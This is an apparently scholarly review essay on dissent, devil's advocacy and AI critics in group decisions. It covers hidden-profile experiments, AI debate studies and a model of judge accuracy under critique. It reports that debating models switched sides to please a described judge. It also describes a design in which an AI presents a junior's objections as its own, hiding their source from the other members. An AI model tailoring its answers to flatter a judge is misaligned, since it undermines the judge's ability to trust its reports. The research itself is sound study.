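An AI critic is an extreme case of the assigned critic. Everyone can know that it objects because somebody set it up to, so Nemeth's results suggest that people will discount it. But it also means that no colleague has to risk being disliked, a risk that makes human critics hold back. Researchers began testing language models in this role in groups in 2024, when Chiang and colleagues had one challenge teams that were making risk predictions. According to Han and Martelaro, the model could improve the teams' decisions under the right conditions and led them to examine the information more carefully.

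Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI critic in groups with unequal power. They put 48 people into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured the safe option, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior also believed that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group worked once without AI and once with a model that posted a gentle counterargument about every eight messages.

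Participants were more satisfied when the AI critic was present. On a seven-point scale, average satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89, and among juniors from 4.08 to 4.96. Satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. Schweiger's conflict groups, by contrast, had been less satisfied. Perhaps people mind an objection less when it comes from a machine, though they may also find it easier to ignore. The juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up, with an average of 4.08 against 3.67 without the AI, and reported workload did not change significantly either. All these results are self-ratings, so they are not evidence that the groups chose better.

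*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 96 people in 24 groups. In some groups, it added a private channel through which the junior could send objections to the AI, which would paraphrase them and post them as its own opinion. The AI also kept posting its own counterarguments so that the seniors could not tell which objections came from the junior. Only the junior knew about the channel.

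Juniors took part more when they had this channel, but they felt less safe, less satisfied and more mentally loaded. The simpler version, in which the AI only raised its own objections, improved satisfaction. About 80% of final decisions across the experiment went the way the seniors preferred. The private channel protected the junior's identity by removing what Nemeth considers valuable, a person visibly standing behind an unpopular view. Lee and colleagues warn that such a system could lead groups to discount human dissent. Each AI condition included only about 12 juniors, so the differences between them need confirmation. The 2025 and 2026 experiments are so alike that they may share some groups, and it would be unwise to count them as independent evidence.

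Han and Martelaro's own experiment comes closer to showing what an openly artificial critic adds. They asked 45 design students, working alone, to redesign a website on which residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed their own work without guidance, and a second worked through written prompts about conflicts between the people affected. A third group received two rounds of four objections from an AI, written from the viewpoints of people such as residents and city staff, in a deliberately adversarial tone. These students knew that an AI had invented the objections.

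Both the written prompts and the AI led students to make more improvements than unguided reflection did and, by their own account, to reconsider more. Much of the benefit therefore did not require a critic. Students who used the AI did generate and discard more ideas than those with the written prompts. These are measures of activity, much like Nemeth's counts of thoughts and solutions, and a proposal can change many times without getting better. Still, the students did not simply defend their first drafts, even though they knew the AI had no stake in the matter.

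### When a debater argues against its own answer

AI debaters seldom choose their own sides, so at least one of them will often have to defend an answer it would not have given itself. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes the debater less convincing. The experiment varied whether the assigned side matched the debater's own answer, whereas Nemeth varied what listeners knew about the critic.

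Carro and colleagues started with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four language models each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its own view. They then reworded the questions and kept only the 145 on which every model stayed consistent. This is a rather minimal notion of belief, and they acknowledge that their method is relatively weak, but it does identify the answer a model gives when nobody has assigned it a side.

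Every pair of models debated every question, with three turns of about 200 words for each debater and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as judge. The researchers summarised the results with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If debater A's rating exceeds debater B's by *d* points, then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

OpenAI's o3 had the highest rating, 110.7, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the lowest, −88.3. The 199-point difference implies that o3 would win about 76% of debates between them. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view than when they did not. Consultants also won more often when arguing for their own view.

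But the sides were probably not equally easy to defend. One question asks whether a web developer should disable users' privacy settings to make a lot of money. If the models and the judge all think the answer is no, a debater arguing "no" will tend to win whether or not believing it helps it argue. Having both models argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but does not remove this problem. When debaters wrote their arguments simultaneously, the judge picked the same answer to a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts, and Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree, so that the same side matches one model's view and opposes another's.

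The quality ratings also suggest that something other than better arguments persuaded the judges. Another model, GPT-5-chat, compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own view, and rated those against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not hold may take more elaborate argument, as lying does for people, though they doubt how far the comparison extends. Perhaps the unpopular side needed more support. In either case, an assigned critic might provide better arguments while persuading fewer judges.

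Letting the debater choose its side would not guarantee sincerity. Models that were given a description of a judge whose character conflicted with their view often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but they rarely switched without a description. Speaking order also affected who won. When one debater could read the other's argument before replying in the same round, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings of models.

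Because the questions had no known answers, Carro and colleagues could not measure whether the judge became more accurate. Even if debaters argue better for what they believe, that helps the judge only when they believe the truth. Suppose a model answers 90% of factual questions correctly and debates a copy of itself. The debater with the true answer has the advantage on those questions, but the debater defending the model's mistake has it on the other 10%, where the judge most needs the debate to expose the mistake.

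## How disagreement brings out facts that members hold separately

Few of the experiments on assigned and sincere critics used tasks with a correct answer, so most could not show whether disagreement makes a group more accurate. Psychologists can test this with a *hidden profile*, a group task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. In the largest experiment to vary disagreement on such a task, groups that started out disagreeing found the right answer more often than groups that started out agreeing, even when no member favoured that answer at first. Among workplace teams, however, disagreement tends to accompany worse results, and it is hard to tell whether the disagreement causes them.

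### Three managers and two sites

Suppose the manufacturer has decided to build its second plant, and three managers must choose between two sites. All three know that site A has cheap land, planning permission and a motorway junction nearby. Site B has six advantages, but each manager knows only two of them. The production manager knows that B has a reliable power supply and room to expand. The sales director knows that two large customers are close by and that a competitor is leaving the area. The finance director knows that the council would pay for an access road and that insurance would cost less.

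If every advantage counts equally, each manager prefers A because she knows of three advantages of A and only two of B. Together, though, the managers know of three advantages of A and six of B, so B is the better site. They would all vote for A, although each has judged correctly on what she knows.

According to *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus first demonstrated in 1985 that groups are bad at solving hidden profiles. When every member had all the information, 83% of their groups chose the best option. When the same information formed a hidden profile, only 18% did. Several later experiments replicated the result.

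### Why the facts stay hidden

One reason is that people share their preferences too early. If the managers begin by saying which site they like, they will find that they agree and think there is little left to discuss. In one group that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues filmed, the members stated their preferences and chose the option they all favoured without mentioning a single fact about any option.

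Even a group that discusses the facts will tend to hear the ones everyone already knows, because more people can mention them. Suppose each manager has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact she knows, independently of the others. The chance that somebody mentions a fact known to all three is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. After the meeting, each manager would know all three advantages of A, her own two advantages of B and, on average, 1.6 of the other four. That makes an average of 3.6 advantages for B against three for A, when the full count is six against three.

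A slight bias towards her first choice could then erase the rest of that lead. People tend to accept facts that support their preference at face value and to examine the others more critically. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, also cites research in which people gave more weight to facts that other members could confirm, and trusted their own information more than other people's. When the finance director mentions the access road, her colleagues hear a fact that counts against their choice and that nobody else can confirm. In some of the research Klocke cites, people stuck to a wrong first choice even after hearing everything they needed to correct it.

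### Choosing a pilot

Disagreement should help with at least the first of these problems, since members who want different things cannot simply notice that they agree. Stasser and Titus expected this in 1985, but their groups reached the right answer 12% of the time when the information was meant to divide the members and 24% of the time when it was meant to unite them. This may not have been a fair test, because they tried to create disagreement by giving members different information, and at most 15 of their 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of preferences.

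Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this difficulty by asking people what they preferred before putting them into groups. Students played an airline's selection committee and had to choose a pilot from four candidates. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as the ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. The best candidate, C, had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

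Each student saw only six attributes per candidate. Among these, C had three good and three bad, while every rival had four good and two bad. In pretests, 87% of students who saw the full information chose C, compared with 11% of those who saw only one member's share.

The students memorised their information, named a favourite and handed their information sheets back. The experimenters then formed groups of three according to these favourites. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best when all the information was considered, and that each member knew things the others did not. The groups had to reach a unanimous decision. Because there were four candidates, all three members could favour different ones without anyone favouring C, which was impossible in an earlier experiment with only three options.

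After discarding some groups because of faulty recordings, the researchers had results for 135:

| Members' position before the discussion | Groups that chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favoured C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Had the full information from the start | 19 of 19 | 100% |

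The most informative groups are those whose members disagreed but all initially preferred a wrong option. Twelve of these groups chose C, the correct one. They could not have reached it by voting, compromising between their favourites or deferring to the member who knew best, because nobody had wanted C. Their members must have changed their minds during the discussion, so an objection can be useful even if the person making it is also wrong. Disagreement therefore does more than make a group more likely to include someone who starts with the correct opinion. But it was only a partial remedy, since the other 34 groups in this position still chose badly.

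How much the members disagreed made little difference. Groups with one dissenter chose C 44% of the time, and groups with three different favourites chose it 43% of the time.

The recordings suggest that disagreement helped by bringing out more information about C, even in groups where nobody supported C. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They also repeated facts more often, and their repetitions were less skewed towards shared facts and towards facts that supported the speaker's favourite. Statistically, the amount of talk about C accounted for the advantage of the groups that disagreed. However, groups that are starting to favour a candidate will talk about that candidate more, so growing support for C may explain some of the extra talk.

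When one member favoured C, 62% of groups chose it. Only a third would have done so if each group had adopted one member's favourite at random. C's supporter had no more information than anyone else and could not have proved the case alone. Presumably the others supplied the missing evidence as they talked, which made a correct minority view easier to defend than a wrong one.

The experimenters could not decide who would favour C, so the students who saw its merits early may also have been better at weighing evidence or at arguing. The comparison between the two kinds of group in which nobody was right avoids this problem, but it is statistically fragile. The difference between 7% and 26% had a *p*-value of 0.044, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. One more success among the 28 groups that agreed would have raised the *p*-value to about 0.11.

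### Hearing a fact and using it

Klocke ran a smaller experiment with a modified version of the pilot task. He divided 90 people into 30 groups of three. Some groups received information that would lead all three members to the same wrong candidate, and others received information that would lead each member to a different wrong one. Some groups also had training beforehand, in which they solved a jigsaw puzzle designed to show either how people neglect unshared facts or how a first preference biases them, and then heard how the same mistake affects group decisions.

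Both kinds of training led groups to discuss more facts, but neither significantly improved their decisions. Disagreement did not improve decisions overall either, though it appeared to help untrained groups, but only by a lenient standard of significance (a one-tailed test at the 10% level). With five groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the larger study.

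Klocke found that members who disagreed were more one-sided in what they told each other, each mostly presenting facts that supported their own favourite. Yet they were less biased in how they evaluated and remembered the information. Klocke suggests that when every candidate has a supporter, each member presents a slanted selection of facts but the group hears a fairer one. Debate before a judge relies on a similar effect, because neither debater has to be balanced so long as the judge hears both.

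This differs from the larger study, in which disagreement reduced one-sidedness. Klocke thinks his participants may have held stronger preferences. His information sheets gave each person good reason to favour a particular candidate, whereas Schulz-Hardt's students saw three equally attractive candidates and chose by personal taste. Disagreement may make people doubt a weak preference but argue harder for a strong one.

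In Klocke's groups, decision quality was almost uncorrelated with how many facts the group discussed. Groups did better when individual members took unfamiliar and unwelcome facts seriously. This fits earlier studies, cited by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, in which groups discussed more information without deciding significantly better. When the finance director mentions the access road, the other two managers may therefore also have to count it in favour of site B for the decision to improve.

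Other attempts to fix the problem have had mixed results. Telling groups to pool their facts before stating any preference improved decisions in one of the experiments Klocke reviews but not in another. Some methods worked, such as telling everyone which member was the expert on which subject, or asking the group to rank all the options instead of choosing one. Ranking helped only groups that met in person.

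### A critic who does not have the missing facts

The disagreement in Schulz-Hardt's groups was sincere, and a chair whose committee already agrees cannot produce it on demand. She can appoint a devil's advocate, but in a hidden profile the advocate knows only some of the facts that favour the better option. The production manager knows nothing against site A, because its three advantages are real, and she knows only two of site B's six advantages. If she were told to attack A, she would do more good by asking her colleagues what they know about B than by looking for faults in A.

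The murder mystery mentioned earlier was a task of this kind, because the members of each group held different clues to the culprit. Groups with a devil's advocate solved it better, but *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports that these groups also had more personal conflict, which the researchers thought might make a good decision harder to put into practice. From similar experiments, the researchers concluded that an advocate might help less when the best option is more deeply hidden.

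Roberto confirmed to a reader of his blog that nobody observed how the advocates behaved. They may have drawn out clues, or only kept the group from settling on a suspect too soon. Roberto said that in his other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they just criticized existing ideas. One would expect the same here, since finding a flaw in the case against one suspect doesn't tell the group who did it.

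### An AI facilitator that does not know the answer

A language model can prompt group members to share what they know without having any of the facts itself. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three candidates for a professorship by text chat. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional. All three members could see four of the attributes, and each could see two more that the others couldn't. The best candidate was the one rated exceptional on the most attributes, four compared with three for each of the others.

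In two-thirds of the groups, a model followed the chat. Each time somebody posted a message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 according to how helpful they would be:

- a summary of the facts mentioned so far;
- a nudge to a member who had said little;
- a devil's advocate message making the case for a rival candidate.

If the best score was above 70, the model wrote and posted the message. In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member had a private assistant whose messages only that member could see.

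Groups without a model chose the right candidate 32.6% of the time (15 of 46), compared with 56.5% (26 of 46) both for groups with a shared facilitator and for groups with private assistants. The model received the candidates' ratings only when members revealed them. However, its instructions listed which member held which attributes, information a human chair might lack, so the shared facilitator could direct a question about teaching, for example, to the right member. This list is similar to the expert labels that had worked in earlier research.

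The result is poor evidence that devil's advocacy itself helped, because Córdova and colleagues did not test the three interventions separately. Nearly every participant received a summary, while 56% of those with a private assistant and 76% of those with a shared facilitator received a devil's advocate message. The summaries alone might have produced most of the gain.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from sharing facts. Groups without a model revealed an average of 1.7 privately held attributes of the best candidate, compared with 1.9 in groups with private assistants and 2.3 in groups with a shared facilitator. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was significant. A group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously. The model may therefore have helped some groups agree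 on an answer that part of the group already favoured. The task was also easier than a strict hidden profile, because one member's own information pointed to the best candidate from the start.

Córdova and colleagues also checked whether the facts each member had seen by the end singled out the best candidate. In 11 of the groups with a model, no member's facts did, yet six of those groups chose that candidate unanimously. One of eight such groups without a model did the same. These numbers are tiny, but they are hard to explain by better pooling of information. An earlier study that Córdova and colleagues cite also gives some reason for caution, because a model led groups to share more information without reliably making them more accurate.

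### When disagreement damages a team

Researchers who study teams distinguish two kinds of conflict. *Task conflict* is disagreement about the work, such as which site to choose. *Relationship conflict* is personal friction, as when the sales director thinks the production manager is arrogant. Textbooks used to teach that task conflict improved performance and relationship conflict harmed it.

A meta-analysis by De Dreu and Weingart found that both task conflict and relationship conflict went with worse performance and lower satisfaction, although textbooks had predicted that task conflict would go with better performance. A later review, *Examining the Pros and Cons of Team Conflict*, gives the correlations with performance as −0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict. These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that each kind of conflict shared about 5% of its variation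 with performance.

The case against task conflict weakened as more studies accumulated. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups and did not find a strong negative association between task conflict and performance. Relationship conflict was still associated with poor results. The *Online Appendix* to another meta-analysis gives correlations with performance of −0.09 for task conflict and −0.28 for relationship conflict, which correspond to less than 1% and about 8% of the variation in performance.

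Results for senior managers are less favourable to disagreement. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about their firm's strategy. They concluded that such disagreement harms firms by souring relations among the managers and disrupting how they exchange and integrate information. This conflicts with the pilot experiment, in which groups that disagreed exchanged more information.

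None of these correlations can show that disagreement caused the poor results. Suppose the manufacturer loses its largest customer. Profits fall, and the managers start to argue about what to do. A researcher who surveys the firm that year will find a lot of disagreement and poor performance, but the lost customer caused both. Poor results can also cause disagreement directly, since people have more to argue about when a plan is failing. And if managers describe past conflicts after they know how things turned out, those in a failing firm may remember more quarrelling than there was. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues make the same objection to studies that found, from people's memories, that disagreement *helps*.

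Samba and colleagues used a path analysis, which estimates how well the data fit a proposed chain of causes. In their proposed chain, disagreement leads to poor relations and poor exchange of information, which lead to poor results. But researchers choose the direction of each link in advance, and a chain running the other way might fit about as well.

An average correlation can also hide opposite effects. If disagreement improves decisions when colleagues trust one another and worsens them when they do not, the average across many teams could be close to zero. The two kinds of conflict are hard to separate. The sales director may hear an objection to site A as a criticism of his judgement, and Waddell's groups had more personal conflict even though their critics were only playing a role.

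The pilot experiment is better evidence about cause, because the researchers arranged the disagreement before the discussion began. But its groups met for less than an hour and had little to lose beyond a chance of winning a music voucher. They had no old quarrels and did not have to work together afterwards. A member of a management board who argues for site B and loses still has to share a budget with the people who chose A, and next time she may keep what she knows to herself. To test whether disagreement still brings out facts under those conditions, researchers would have to randomly assign it to teams that stay together for months, and no study in these reviews appears to have done so.

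## Producing a counterargument and recognising one

A group that has pooled all its facts can still accept a bad argument if nobody notices the flaw. One person may find the flaw unaided, while another sees it only after someone points it out. An opponent can point out flaws to a judge, but the judge still has to tell real flaws from invented ones. The case for debate before a weaker judge therefore depends on people being much better at recognising sound objections than at producing them. Experiments on reasoning provide some evidence that they are, mostly from problems whose answers are easy to check once explained.

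### How much a critic can add

Suppose the accountant checks 100 answers to questions about geological surveys, and half of the answers are wrong. She accepts an answer unless she finds a flaw in it. On her own she finds the flaw in 20% of the wrong answers, so she rejects 10 of those 50. She also accepts all 50 correct answers, which makes her right 60 times.

Now a critic reads each answer first and tells her what is wrong with it. Without the critic, she would have accepted 40 wrong answers. The critic finds the flaw in 80% of them, or 32, and she recognises 75% of those flaws as real, which saves her from 24 mistakes. But the critic also raises false objections, which lead her to reject 15% of the 50 correct answers, or 7.5 on average, so she is now right 76.5 times.

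In general, let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *p* the chance that the judge finds a flaw alone, *q* the chance that the critic finds one she missed, and *v* the chance that she recognises it. Let *h* be the rate at which false objections make her reject correct answers. Then

gain in accuracy = (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)*qv* − *ch*.

These numbers are invented and the model is only an illustration, but it helps show what happens when the judge changes and the critic does not. Throughout the table, *c* is 0.5, *q* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.15.

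| Flaws the judge finds alone (*p*) | Flaws she recognises when told (*v*) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 60% | 76.5% |
| 70% | 75% | 85% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 58.9% |

Debate can help a judge who finds few flaws on her own much more than one who already finds most of them, but only if she can recognise a flaw when someone points it out. With these numbers, a judge who finds 20% of flaws alone has to recognise about 23% of the rest to break even. If she recognises only 20%, the false objections harm her judgement slightly more than the real ones improve it.

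The result also depends on how often the answers are right. If 90% of them are correct, the judge in the first row scores 92% alone and about 83% with the critic, because there are few mistakes to catch and many correct answers to reject by mistake. A sensible judge would then become harder to persuade, and a critic who is free to report no problem would raise fewer false objections, but neither adjustment happens automatically.

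If the judge never finds a flaw on her own, the critic always finds one, and half the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy is ½ + ½(*v* − *h*). The formula for consultancy has the same form, so listening again does not improve the accuracy of a judge who agrees with everything she hears.

The model leaves out the defender's reply. A good reply can rebut a false objection to a correct answer, as when the debater explained that the piles go down to rock, well below the soft clay. But a skilful defender can also explain away a real flaw, so replies may lower both *h* and *v*. The model also treats finding and recognising as separate abilities, although both draw on the same knowledge. An accountant who knows too little about soil to find a mistake in the survey may also know too little to understand the mistake when a critic describes it. Researchers have measured how far recognition lags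 behind finding among AI critics and judges, but the older evidence comes from people.

### Writing reasons against one's own answer

The easiest way to get more objections is to ask the judge for them. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. They gave volunteers general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and stated how likely it was to be right, from 50% to 100%.

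In the first experiment, 73 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For another ten, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against each of the two options. In the second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first, and then one group wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Koriat and colleagues compared the results with the same people's answers to ordinary questions, as shown below. Overconfidence here is average stated confidence minus the percentage of correct answers.

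| What people wrote | Correct answers, without and with writing | Overconfidence in points, without and with writing |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 62.9%, 66.9% | 9.1, 2.8 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 62.4%, 62.2% | 9.8, 9.4 |
| One reason against their answer | 63.8%, 65.3% | 7.4, 5.2 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5%, 64.6% | 6.7, 5.7 |

Listing all the reasons cut overconfidence by more than two-thirds. Listing a single contrary reason significantly improved calibration, but listing a single supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of supporting reasons anyway. None of the increases in correct answers was statistically significant. The four-point rise in the first experiment may be real, but people mainly learned how much they did not know.

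That is roughly what we should expect when judges have to think of the objections themselves. Someone who has never heard of the Sabines can write that "Sabine" doesn't sound Indian and recognise that this is a weak reason, but writing won't supply the fact they are missing. The accountant could likewise remind herself that surveys are sometimes wrong. This might reasonably lower her confidence from 90% to 70%, but it wouldn't tell her which answer to choose.

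People also found contrary reasons hard to write. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in the contrary-reason group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, though the improvement in calibration was still significant with them included. Among people who wrote one reason of each kind, the contrary reason was often just a doubt about the supporting one. For example, "I think I read this in a history book, but I may be misremembering" gives no independent reason to prefer the other answer, whereas an opponent arguing for that answer would have tried harder to find one.

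Other researchers have used versions of this exercise against different biases. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) traced several biases to a failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 people in all, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their first impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite, or giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable, worked better than telling them to be fair and unbiased. Considering the opposite gives people something specific to do, while someone told to be fair may believe she already is.

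Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the idea to *anchoring*, the tendency for estimates to drift towards whatever number people have just heard. If the operations director says that orders will grow by 30%, her colleagues' own forecasts will probably move closer to 30%. Experts who listed arguments against a suggested figure were less influenced by it, which improves an estimate only when the figure is a bad one. Listing arguments may help the manufacturer's managers, who know enough about orders to say why 30% might be too high, but it is less likely to help the accountant, who may not know enough to do so.

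### When objections are hard to find

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, predicted that trying to think of ten reasons against a view would be worse for judgement than trying to think of one or two. A person who struggles to think of ten may take the difficulty as a sign that few exist, and become more attached to her original view than if she had stopped at two.

They tested this on *hindsight bias*, people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that they would have predicted it. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. In the second experiment, with 79 students, most also learned who had won. Some of these students were then asked to list two or ten ways the other side could have won. Everyone told the result estimated how probable they would have thought it if they hadn't been told. Students who did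 not know the outcome put the probability of a given side's winning at 48% on average. Those who knew it and listed nothing said 58%, those asked for two alternatives said 54%, and those asked for ten said 68%.

The students with the longer task came up with nearly nine alternatives on average. They had far more material against the actual outcome than those who listed two, but still thought that outcome more likely. They also rated the task as much harder. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, reported a similar effect for a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. The effect disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

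These findings need more caution than most. Sanna left the University of Michigan in 2012, several months after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn presented evidence of odd statistical patterns in his work, according to Retraction Watch's *University of Michigan psychologist resigns following concerns by statistical sleuth Simonsohn* (2012). Journals retracted eight of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*. The psychologist Uli Schimmack later examined some of the papers still in print, including the 2002 paper. In Replication Index's *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), he reported that all nine effects from Sanna's papers in a meta-analysis of such studies were larger than one standard deviation, which was not typical of other researchers' results. He recommended excluding them from future meta-analyses and not citing them as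 evidence for specific claims.

Norbert Schwarz, who wrote both hindsight papers with Sanna, replied that he had no reason to think the patterns would fail to replicate. He said the theory predicts the direction of an effect but not its size, which varies with the topic and with what people know about it. That answers the complaint that the effects were bigger than average, but it doesn't explain why one researcher's effects were so consistently big. These experiments provide, at most, a plausible hypothesis that someone else should test, so it would be unwise to conclude from them that long lists of objections backfire.

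The inference that Sanna and colleagues attributed to their students is not always a mistake. A search that turns up nothing is evidence for an answer, provided that the searcher would probably have found a flaw if there were one. In the model above,

probability that the answer is correct after a fruitless search = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

If half the answers are correct, a judge who finds 70% of flaws should be about 77% confident that an answer is correct after finding no flaw in it, while a judge who finds only 20% should be about 56% confident, barely above the 50% she started with. The accountant would therefore be wrong to feel as reassured as a geologist would after finding no problem in the survey.

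A critic can help a judge even without persuading her. Suppose he does his best to attack an answer and she remains unconvinced. If she recognises 75% of the real flaws he points out, the answer is now about 73% likely to be correct. If she recognises only 20%, it is about 56% likely to be correct, the same as before the criticism. So she is justified in feeling more confident in an answer that survives criticism only if she would have recognised a valid objection.

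Distraction also makes objections harder to find, and it is useful in experiments because researchers can add it without changing the argument. In *Distraction can enhance or reduce yielding to propaganda* (1976), Petty, Wells and Brock had students track flashes on a screen while listening to a persuasive message. Some heard weak arguments that were easy to answer, and others heard strong ones. Distraction made the weak version more persuasive and the strong version less so, apparently because students had less chance to think of objections to the weak arguments or appreciate the strong ones.

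A judge who is tired, or on the fortieth page of a transcript, will miss flaws she could have found when fresh, so an opponent has more to contribute. But she will also be worse at recognising when the opponent's objection is good, and adding a second debater doubles the amount she has to read.

### One's own argument from a stranger's mouth

Producing and recognising a counterargument are easier to compare if people judge the same argument in both situations. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) used a trick to arrange this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They gave 237 people recruited online five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain each answer they chose. They then showed the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and let people change their answers.

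On one problem, the researchers presented a participant's own answer and explanation as another participant's, and told her that she had originally given a different answer. This different answer was the correct one if she had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

About half the participants (53%) said afterwards that they had noticed something, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The others rejected 56% of their own explanations. They rejected 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for right answers, so they could tell good arguments from bad to some extent. In a second experiment with 174 people, these rates were 69% and 43%.

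The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own reasoning while writing it down. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it. They changed only 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference too small to suggest that writing a justification helped them find mistakes. Minutes later, they judged the same kind of explanation much more harshly because it appeared to come from someone else and to contradict them.

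Participants' accuracy on the disguised problem rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but the trick itself could account for most of that rise. The researchers had told the 59% who were wrong at first that the right answer was the one they had chosen. If everyone had kept the answer attributed to them without reading the argument, 59% would have been right. The difference between the two rejection rates is better evidence that people were judging the arguments.

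It also gives a rough idea of *v* and *h*. In the first experiment, a valid argument persuaded 59% of the people who thought they had answered otherwise, and an invalid one persuaded 34%. If we use these rates instead of the invented 75% and 15%, a judge who finds 20% of flaws alone improves only from 60% to about 62%. The rates from the second experiment, 57% and 31%, bring her to about 63%. The participants were paid 70 cents for a ten-minute task, and a good debater would have written clearer explanations than they did. Still, judges can be well above chance at telling valid arguments from invalid ones and gain very little from hearing an opponent.

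People who had answered correctly were more likely to notice the trick. In the first experiment, 64% of them noticed it, compared with 41% of those who had answered wrongly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of those who missed it were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. If so, part of their apparent laziness about their own arguments was a lack of effort throughout the experiment. That would not explain why they rejected more bad explanations than good ones, but attentive judges may do better than these participants' recognition rates suggest.

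A more serious difficulty in applying this result to debate is that the participants who rejected their own bad arguments already had everything they needed to see the flaw. They had not looked hard enough the first time, and disagreement gave them a reason to look again. The manufacturer's managers might be in the same position when they approve a sales forecast that any of them could have faulted. But the accountant lacks the knowledge to assess the survey, and she won't gain it by having a reason to look harder.

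Trouche and colleagues relate their result to older findings that people who agree with a conclusion check the argument for it less carefully and are worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. This is one way a judge's prior beliefs can affect a debate, because she will check a debater's arguments less carefully if she already favours that debater's answer.

### Problems that are easy once explained

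The best evidence that people can recognise arguments they did not think of comes from puzzles like this one, which the psychologist Hugo Mercier uses in his talks. Peter is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Henry. Peter is married and Henry is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "we can't tell".

The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, then she is a married person looking at Henry, who is not. If she isn't, then Peter, who is married, is looking at an unmarried person. It is tempting to answer that we can't tell, because we aren't told whether Linda is married. But someone who would never have thought of splitting the problem into two cases can check each of them in a few seconds.

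Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave people arguments against the answers they had chosen on problems with demonstrably correct solutions. Many then adopted the correct answer. Each person judged a supplied argument alone, which is close to the situation debate is supposed to create. The result also fits findings from groups, where one member who has the solution can often convince the rest, a pattern usually called "truth wins" (*Reasoning and Argumentation*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

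Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, found that the counterintuitive correct answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. One possible reason is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examines this difference as an explanation of why people generally give their own opinions more weight. A critic who says only that an answer is wrong, without explaining the mistake, leaves the judge not knowing the reasons for the criticism.

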